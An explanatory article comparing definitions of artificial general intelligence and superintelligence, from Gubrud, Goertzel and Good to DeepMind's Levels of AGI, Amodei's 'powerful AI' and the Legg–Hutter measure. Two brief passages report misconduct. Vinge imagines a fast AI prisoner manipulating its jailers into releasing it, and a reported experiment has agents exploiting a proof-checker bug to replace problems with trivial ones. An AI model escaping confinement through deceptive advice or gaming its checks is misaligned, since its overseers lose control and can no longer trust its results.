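# Competing definitions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

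## What the term AGI means and what a definition must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability comparable to a human's. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. Researchers, companies and journalists roughly agree on this, but they disagree about how broad the ability must be, in what respect it must be comparable, and which humans to compare it with. Many people who use the term never specify these things. For example, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave no definition, test or threshold when he declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, as the AGI Society, an association of researchers, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

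### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that fully automated arms production would push rival powers to build up their arsenals before considering the consequences. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which had enough general knowledge, and could reason from it well enough, to replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or have any other ability the job did not require.

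The term did not spread from there. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful AI, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI, as Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). An email to friends asking for something better brought "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls learning of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers put the coinage in 2001, in a paper discussed below.)

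The term "strong AI" already existed, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

They wanted to contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a single task or a small family of tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that implied everyone else's research was frivolous. Some of that narrow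 research, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the whole field.

The term AGI had a different meaning in each of its two origins. Gubrud considered only whether a machine could replace a person at work. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems new to the system. Both ideas still appear in current definitions.

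### Generality and level

"General" describes how many kinds of thing a system can do. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. The first large ones were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) uses these two examples to show that how many things a system can do is independent of how well it does them. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because the "G" requires only generality, and that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

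In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed the *Levels of AGI* framework, which rates AI systems on both performance and generality. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes performance in the framework as how a system compares with humans at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. The framework classifies AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as narrow but gives it the second-highest performance grade, "Virtuoso".

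On that wording, the two dimensions are not quite independent, because breadth depends on the target level. An early language model was broad if the target was an unskilled person's work but narrow if it was an expert's. Breadth is also a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the framework's two bins, narrow and general, with a five-grade scale. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist even in people. "General" can then only mean general enough, which requires someone to set a threshold.

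### Five choices

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A definition must also specify what it measures and what threshold it sets.

Most definitions measure performance, meaning which tasks a system can do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Other writers look for originality, meaning ideas or methods that nobody has had before. Still others look at the effect on the world, such as the replacement of paid labour or a change as large as the industrial revolution. AI that causes a change that large is usually called "transformative AI". There is no standard way to convert a measure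 of one of these properties into a measure of another. Aguilera Briones compares three leading proposals and concludes that each measures a different quantity. Performance is the easiest property to observe, but *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system with enough narrow skills can meet a performance-based definition without being what anyone had in mind.

Then there are the people on the other side of the comparison, the reference group. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" defines nothing, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or a way to combine abilities into one score. That is right about the bare phrase. It is less of a problem for someone willing to name a group, and several researchers have:

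- Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult.
- The *Levels of AGI* framework uses skilled adults.
- For superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, move the comparison up to large organisations.

These groups differ greatly in skill. The median adult cannot read an X-ray, so a system could outperform that adult with very little skill and still be far worse than the median radiologist. A system that matched the median practitioner of every profession would already have a wider range of expertise than any one person.

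The range of tasks that AGI is expected to perform has narrowed over the decades, with each step bringing it closer to what software could already do. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that the machine should walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots proved hard to build, in line with Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Mitchell says that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes the same narrowing, from any human task to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those. *Defining AI Agents*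 (2026) reports that in the *Levels of AGI* framework, physical ability makes a system more general but is not a requirement.

A threshold for AGI must specify both a level of performance and a share of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the levels in the DeepMind framework: "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The framework defines the share less precisely, as "most" tasks, and Scientific American notes that the original paper specified neither the tasks nor how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. A definition must also specify how to combine the scores. If they are averaged, excellent arithmetic can offset a lack of memory. Burnell and colleagues avoid this by plotting ten mental faculties separately, from perception to social cognition, and treating a score below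 the human median on even one as a significant weakness.

Finally, a definition must specify the conditions of the test. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of giving a single answer. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts agents into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Either figure is defensible, because the standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the adapter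 lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as a person taking the test would.

Burnell and colleagues admit that scoring the whole system, including its harness, is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still prefer it because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, and because users get the whole system. At a minimum, they want the human volunteers to have the same tools. Some difficulties remain even then, since a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once either side can go online.

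Time and money are conditions too. A system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first ARC-AGI test, each task cost about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Chollet's figures in Science News. An employer has to consider these costs, though someone who only wants to know whether a machine can solve a problem at all may ignore them.

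### One system, six verdicts

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose testers try a system called Tally on 100 desk tasks and 25 manual tasks. Tally beats the median adult at 92 of the desk tasks, but it beats the median person trained for the task at only 55. It completes none of the manual tasks. If the computing for a task may cost no more than a person's wages for the same work, Tally beats the median adult at only 61 desk tasks. It also needs thousands of rounds to learn a new card game that an adult learns in ten.

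Under the starting definition, an AI system is AGI if it outperforms the median adult at 90% of desk tasks, at any cost. Each later row of the table changes only one part of this definition.

| What changes | New setting | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting definition | 92 of 100 | Yes |
| Property | Learns a new game as fast as an adult | Thousands of rounds against ten | No |
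| Reference group | Median person trained for the task | 55 of 100 | No |
| Range of tasks | Manual tasks included | 92 of 125, or 74% | No |
| Threshold | 95% of tasks | 92 of 100 | No |
| Test conditions | Cost no higher than human wages | 61 of 100 | No |

Two people could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether Tally is AGI. More testing would not help them, but knowing why they are asking would. A firm planning its staffing needs the row about wages, while a researcher studying how machines learn needs the row about card games.

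Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on real definitions, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on performance. It failed under three others, and under an economic definition the evidence was inconclusive. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The sources are from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are out of date, but the disagreement between definitions does not depend on the year.

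### Jagged capabilities

Tally's mix of strong desk work and hopeless card play is exaggerated, but such unevenness is not strange. Researchers call a profile jagged when it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes AI that is highly competent at some tasks but makes many errors on neighboring ones, with little to warn users which tasks it will get wrong. Gans cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

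The causes of jagged competence are still unclear. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small network trained on a task that depended on an intermediate sum. The network learned the sum unevenly, and the gaps accounted for some but not all of its failures. Researchers rarely know what the intermediate steps are in a large model.

The examples change quickly. In early 2025, Science News could still cite models that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". By late 2026, the best results were far more advanced. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a famous open problem. Yet Burnell and colleagues observed the same year that many current systems learn only during training or within the material they are given, and do not keep accumulating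 skills as a person does.

When people were the only general intelligences, nobody had to decide whether performance, learning, originality or economic effect should define general intelligence, because human abilities tend to come together. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many explain this by a common "g factor", which was one reason Goertzel liked the word "general". Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also learn a new filing system and remember last month's client, so examiners do not test for these abilities. By the same reasoning, a machine that performed like a person would presumably also learn like one, hold down a job and sometimes have new ideas.

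That inference fails for a jagged system. Mitchell argues that a machine with a human's exam score may not be able to do what a human with that score can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan doubts that tests of general intelligence measure anything so fundamental even in people. He thinks they reflect what a culture teaches and values at a given time. If Lupyan is right, there is little reason to expect the same set of abilities in a machine whose training differs greatly from a human upbringing.

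Because AI abilities are jagged, the rule for combining scores can also decide whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57% in 2025, despite a critical deficit in storing long-term memories. If the weakest ability decides, AGI arrives only when the last such deficit is gone, and by then the system will probably be far better than people at mathematics and programming. Under that strict rule, the first AGI may closely resemble a superintelligence. Gubrud expected something similar in 1997, because a machine does not tire, has instant access to calculators and databases, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability."

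## Superintelligence defined by speed, scale and quality of thinking

Definitions of superintelligence are older than the term AGI. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of a technological singularity to this paper. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming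 Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's passage, including the forecast that such a machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and its only threshold is that the machine must be "far" better. It sets no condition on speed or cost. Comparing the machine with individuals weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion, because designing a modern computer takes thousands of engineers at several companies. A machine could be better than any one of them at every part of the job and still fall short of all of them together, unless it also worked much faster or ran in many copies.

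### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo summarise Bostrom's definition of a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

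Speed and number are easy to quantify. Bostrom expected digital minds to have components about ten million times faster than neurons, with signals between them travelling about two million times faster. A mind made of such parts could still think slowly if each thought took billions of operations. Quality is harder to quantify because nobody has a unit for it, and it is unclear what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability.

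The forms suit different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. A collective needs work that it can split up, loses time to communication, and has members who still work at ordinary speed. For these reasons, *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can, at least as well. Even a group whose members know different things may not be an exception, because one fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

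Bostrom adds that the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning what each can do as it stands, but not in "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. For example, a fast enough team of human-level engineers could design a mind of higher quality. This is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion, and it may be right as a forecast. But indirect reach does not help to classify a system, because if what a system could eventually build counted as its own ability, humanity would count as superintelligent as soon as superintelligence was possible at all.

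### Is speed enough?

A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. An otherwise ordinary, well-trained engineer who thought at that speed and never tired would have about five and a half years of thinking time in a weekend, enough to learn a new field from textbooks, read a few thousand papers and check a long proof several times.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used a more extreme case to argue against keeping such a machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for them. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that incidentally led to release. Vinge called this only "weak superhumanity" and said strong superhumanity would need more than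 speed. As an example, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

A dog presumably could not learn algebra however long it thought, but people are not obviously in the same position. In a few thousand years, with the help of one another's notes, they went from counting on their fingers to quantum mechanics, so another thousand years of human-level thought might achieve a great deal. The crux is whether some ideas are out of reach for people however long they think. A comment in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, from a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives a reason to doubt that any are. People can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, very slowly. They could therefore compute anything a quality superintelligence computes, and the difference in quality would be a large difference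 in speed.

A person could in principle imitate a better mind by carrying out its computations by hand, but this would be extremely slow. If a language model performs 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word, a person taking ten seconds per operation would need about 63,000 years to produce one word. A thousandfold speed-up, which would help an engineer a great deal, would still leave 63 years per word. Someone would also have to supply the program, and the person working through it would not need to understand any of the results.

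Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the parts of a task that happen outside the mind. Suppose a new drug takes ten years of thinking followed by five years of trials. The thousandfold speed-up cuts the thinking to less than four days but leaves the trials unchanged, so the project still takes about five years, a third of the original fifteen.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Scale is easier to discuss with a real case. One is the proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which one of several groups of OpenAI's agents found in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the successful group at "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents" and the time to a solution at about 88 hours. The arithmetic is short:

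- 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours
- 880,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 100 years

This is a century of continuous work, or 440 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Each million comes to a little over one dollar per agent-hour.

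An agent-hour differs from an hour of a person's work. OpenAI also reports that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, while resolving the problem. Dividing by the agent-hours gives about 41 tokens a second for each agent. If a token is three quarters of an English word, each agent wrote about 110,000 words an hour, roughly twelve times as fast as a person talks. A person would have to talk without stopping for about 1,200 years to produce as many words as the agents did in their century of work. The comparison is crude, since an agent may write pages of steps that a mathematician would see at once, or reach in one sentence a result that would take the mathematician a week.

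The figure of 880,000 is also probably too high. OpenAI moved agents from other problems during the run, so many cannot have worked on this one for the full 88 hours. The total includes work that came to nothing, since some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to prove that it can break down. It also counts background reading once for every agent that did it.

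The agents coordinated partly by sending 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent-hour, and wrote some 48,000 tokens for each message they sent. OpenAI's staff also organised part of the effort. They chose to concentrate on this problem after a smaller group had solved a related one, and gave the agents that solution to start from. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others, and partway through they switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The run therefore combined more agents with better ones, and the published account does not show how much each contributed.

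In the smaller effort, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the related problem, or some 5,000 agent-hours, which is about seven months of work for one agent. The main run used up to 176 times as much work but took less than twice as long. One agent working for a century could build each idea on the one before, but in the actual run no chain of reasoning could last longer than 88 hours, or about 45 days of continuous talking at the same conversion rate. This was evidently enough for the proof, but it might not be for a problem whose steps have to come one after another.

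The agents also never had to wait for an experiment, because they could test their ideas by reasoning and running code. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. By contrast, a century of agent work on a disease would mostly have to wait for cells to grow.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, combines all three of Bostrom's forms in one definition. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and instead writes "powerful AI", which he summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It has all the interfaces available to a person working remotely, including video and control of a mouse and keyboard, and can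 work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work on separate tasks or together.

One million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people who never sleep. At a hundred times human speed, they would do as much as a hundred million. Most of the system's superiority over humanity comes from its speed and the number of copies. The definition demands less in quality of thinking than Vinge's strong superhumanity, because the system only has to surpass the best people in each field, though no person has ever done so in most fields at once. The definition does not specify which fields are "relevant" or how many make "most".

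Amodei does not expect such a country to transform the world within days. He proposes applying the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence as well as to labour and capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence may likewise achieve little when other limits apply. Experiments take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Human laws and habits change slowly, and the laws of physics set fixed limits.

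In biology, however, Amodei thinks that more intelligence would help a great deal. Perhaps half of all progress comes from major discoveries, usually new techniques for measuring or altering living things, which occur about once a year. Amodei believes that many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold, and cites the gene-editing method CRISPR as evidence. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More or better researchers might have noticed sooner. Still, Amodei chose the example with hindsight, and it does not show how many other discoveries had to wait for an instrument or a result.

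Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeated the definition word for word, then asked national security advisers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. The essay is about risk, and Fortune (2026) led its report with the idea that this country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century. The illustration is more demanding than the definition, so a system could meet the definition and still fall well short of the illustration. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most fields has become "much more capable than any", and millions of copies have become 50 million.

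### A measure without people

All these definitions compare a machine with people. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that leaves people out. It is called universal intelligence, or the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
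- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It can be a board game, a maze or a simulated economy.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
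- Σ means that the products are added up over all environments that a computer could generate.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

A toy example with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
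|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist wins, and the generalist would need a reward of more than 0.57 in every environment to overtake it. Adding an endless series of environments with weights of 1/16, 1/32 and so on would not be enough. Even if the specialist failed at all the new ones, the generalist's total would only approach 0.5, the specialist's score. This toy case exaggerates the problem, because in the real measure a single environment need not have half the weight, and the complex environments are so numerous that together they can count for a lot. But adding up performance over all environments does not guarantee that a broad agent ranks above a narrow one.

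Nobody can calculate the real score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and the weights cannot be computed. Finding a short program for an environment gives an upper limit on its complexity, K(μ), but confirming the exact value would require ruling out every shorter program. This is impossible in general, because some of those programs will still be running whenever one stops to check, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will eventually finish.

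The score also depends on the language used to measure a program's length or, in the theory, on which universal computer serves as the reference machine. If a different reference machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.4375. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed. In effect, choosing the reference machine plays the same role as choosing the tasks in a more ordinary definition. A difference of just ten bits in complexity can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Theorists often regard the choice as unimportant because a fixed-length translation program lets any universal machine imitate any other, so complexities can differ only by a constant. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice may matter in practice.

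The formula has no term for time, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second. Vinge's sped-up dog likewise scores the same as an ordinary dog. The measure therefore isolates something close to Bostrom's quality, the form of superintelligence that had no unit of measurement.

Hutter's AIXI agent has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all the hypotheses. It explores when information is likely to increase later reward, and stops once it is sure enough. AIXI is the best on average across environments, but a specialised program can beat it in a particular one. Because AIXI is a way of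 learning, the fair comparison is with a language model's whole training process, or with the trained model after AIXI has seen the same data.

Like the score, AIXI is not computable. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the simple ones need impractically large increases for small gains. AIXI also considers only computable environments, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself. Meulemans and colleagues proposed a fix for this in 2025. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build one. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one. One could restrict the sum to tasks of human interest, but someone would have to choose those tasks, and much of the measure's appeal is that it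 doesn't depend on human judgment.

### From one median person to tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score only as background in *From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026 and has since revised. Because intelligence is continuous on that scale, they see no need for exact thresholds and describe two regions of the scale in words. They describe AGI as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which the *Levels of AGI* framework calls "Competent".

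They require a superintelligence to outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and so make "better than humans" a moving target. Without this limit, the experts could in the extreme case build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

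Ten thousand experts working for ten years would put in 100,000 working years. OpenAI's run, at 440 working years, was less than half of one per cent of that, or about 5 per cent if each agent-hour is counted as twelve person-hours. The definition concerns results, so a superintelligence would not have to put in as many hours as the experts, but the comparison shows how much higher this bar is than Good's single clever person.

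Nobody could carry out the test, because it would need a control group of ten thousand experts isolated with 2010 computers. Judges would have to guess what the experts could have done. Genewein and colleagues call the experts hypothetical and say that measuring general superhuman intelligence with a finite benchmark is an unsolved problem. They considered another definition that needs no hypothetical experts, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people no longer improves its performance. They rejected it because it could be even harder to meet, and because people would still have to put the system's work to use. Their definitions also leave a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall in that gap, even though they agree that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

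They expect AI to pass the human level because digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. The table lists the six advantages they name and the form of superintelligence in Bostrom's scheme that each mainly supports.

| Advantage | What it allows | Bostrom's form |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | Faster reasoning, or more lines of reasoning at once | Speed, sometimes quality |
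| Memory | Keeping far more in mind, and memorising much of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | Speed |
| Exact copying | Duplicating skills and memories, and starting or stopping copies as needed | Collective |
| Shared experience | Passing what one copy learns to all the others | Collective |

Only one row is mainly about quality, where the evidence is also least certain. The report mentions Neil Lawrence's argument that people's slow communication may even be useful, because it forces them to compress what they know into deep, general ideas. A machine that can take in and send out everything might never need to compress what it knows.

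The advantages in speed and number depend on the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends in hardware and software hold. After ten years at that rate, a run that now costs $4 million would cost about $4. Many households could then afford to meet a definition that required 10,000 agents, or a million.

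### Does a collective count as one superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues largely avoid this question. They set the bar for superintelligence so high that any system that meets it would be far beyond any individual, and they allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. They add that if millions or billions of human-level systems ran at many times human speed, it would be hard to argue that together they were not a superintelligence.

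If only performance matters, they are right. But a large company can already design an airliner, which no individual can, and few people would call the company superintelligent. Bostrom's definition excludes it by requiring a collective to outstrip "any current cognitive system", which includes existing companies. Good's definition compares a machine only with individuals, but a company still fails it because of the word "all", since a company cannot far surpass the best novelist at writing novels. A collective of AI systems would also have to far surpass individuals at every intellectual task, including those that cannot be divided among its members.

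It can also be unclear whether a collective acts as a single agent. The report describes an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. If "one superintelligence" means a single agent with a single aim, the group did not qualify. Anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence, as the signatories of a public statement did in 2025, might still care more about what such a group can do than about whether it is united.

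It is also uncertain how much a collective gains from each new member. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. The participant blames the way science is organised, saying that scientists cannot read, let alone use, most of what their colleagues produce. A graphene researcher replies that the easy experiments have already been done. The first graphene paper needed a few wires and some simple measurements, whereas a publishable experiment some years later needed a spotless stack of several materials. The first participant's counts are informal, but Genewein and colleagues cite a more careful study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes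 about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If organisation is the problem, AI collectives may do much better than people, because their members can exchange information quickly and an AI manager could, almost literally, talk to every employee. If the remaining problems are harder, better communication will not make them easier. A laboratory could still add 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, but it would have to keep adding them.

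Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. Human groups gain much from members with different skills, and nobody yet knows how far copies with different instructions can do the same. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, suspects a deeper limit. He thinks systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. The report suggests that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. It nevertheless holds that large groups of such models might become superhuman through scale. That seems right for problems that existing concepts can solve. For other problems, it depends on whether each member can contribute at least a little that is new, as people did over thousands of years, because adding members won't help if none of them can.

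## AGI as matching the mental abilities of a human adult

Comparing a system with a single adult is more practical than comparing it with ten thousand hypothetical experts, once the adult and the test have been specified. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework ranks a system among people on each task. *A Definition of AGI* instead adds up a system's scores on ten mental abilities.

### The Levels of AGI

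In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests before building the *Levels of AGI* framework. One was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The researchers set this test aside because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

They drew six principles from the review. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should require both breadth and skill. It should cover mental tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, and leave physical tasks optional. Being able to do a task should be enough, even if laws or safety worries keep the system from doing it outside the laboratory. The tasks should be ones people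 value in real life, even if they are harder to score than an exam. Finally, the definition should have several levels, like those for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold.

The result is a grid, with examples from 2023 that Morris and colleagues placed only approximately.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
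| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

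A system's overall level is the minimum that it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple programs. At most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, they were only Emerging, so "Emerging AGI" was the overall rating. The framework's 2025 update still gave that rating, according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

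At the Competent level and above, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. If the task is writing English, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd's practical reason for this rule is that employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random.

Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. Under their own rule, it needed to beat 90% of the people who can draw. That standard is much harder to meet, especially since DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

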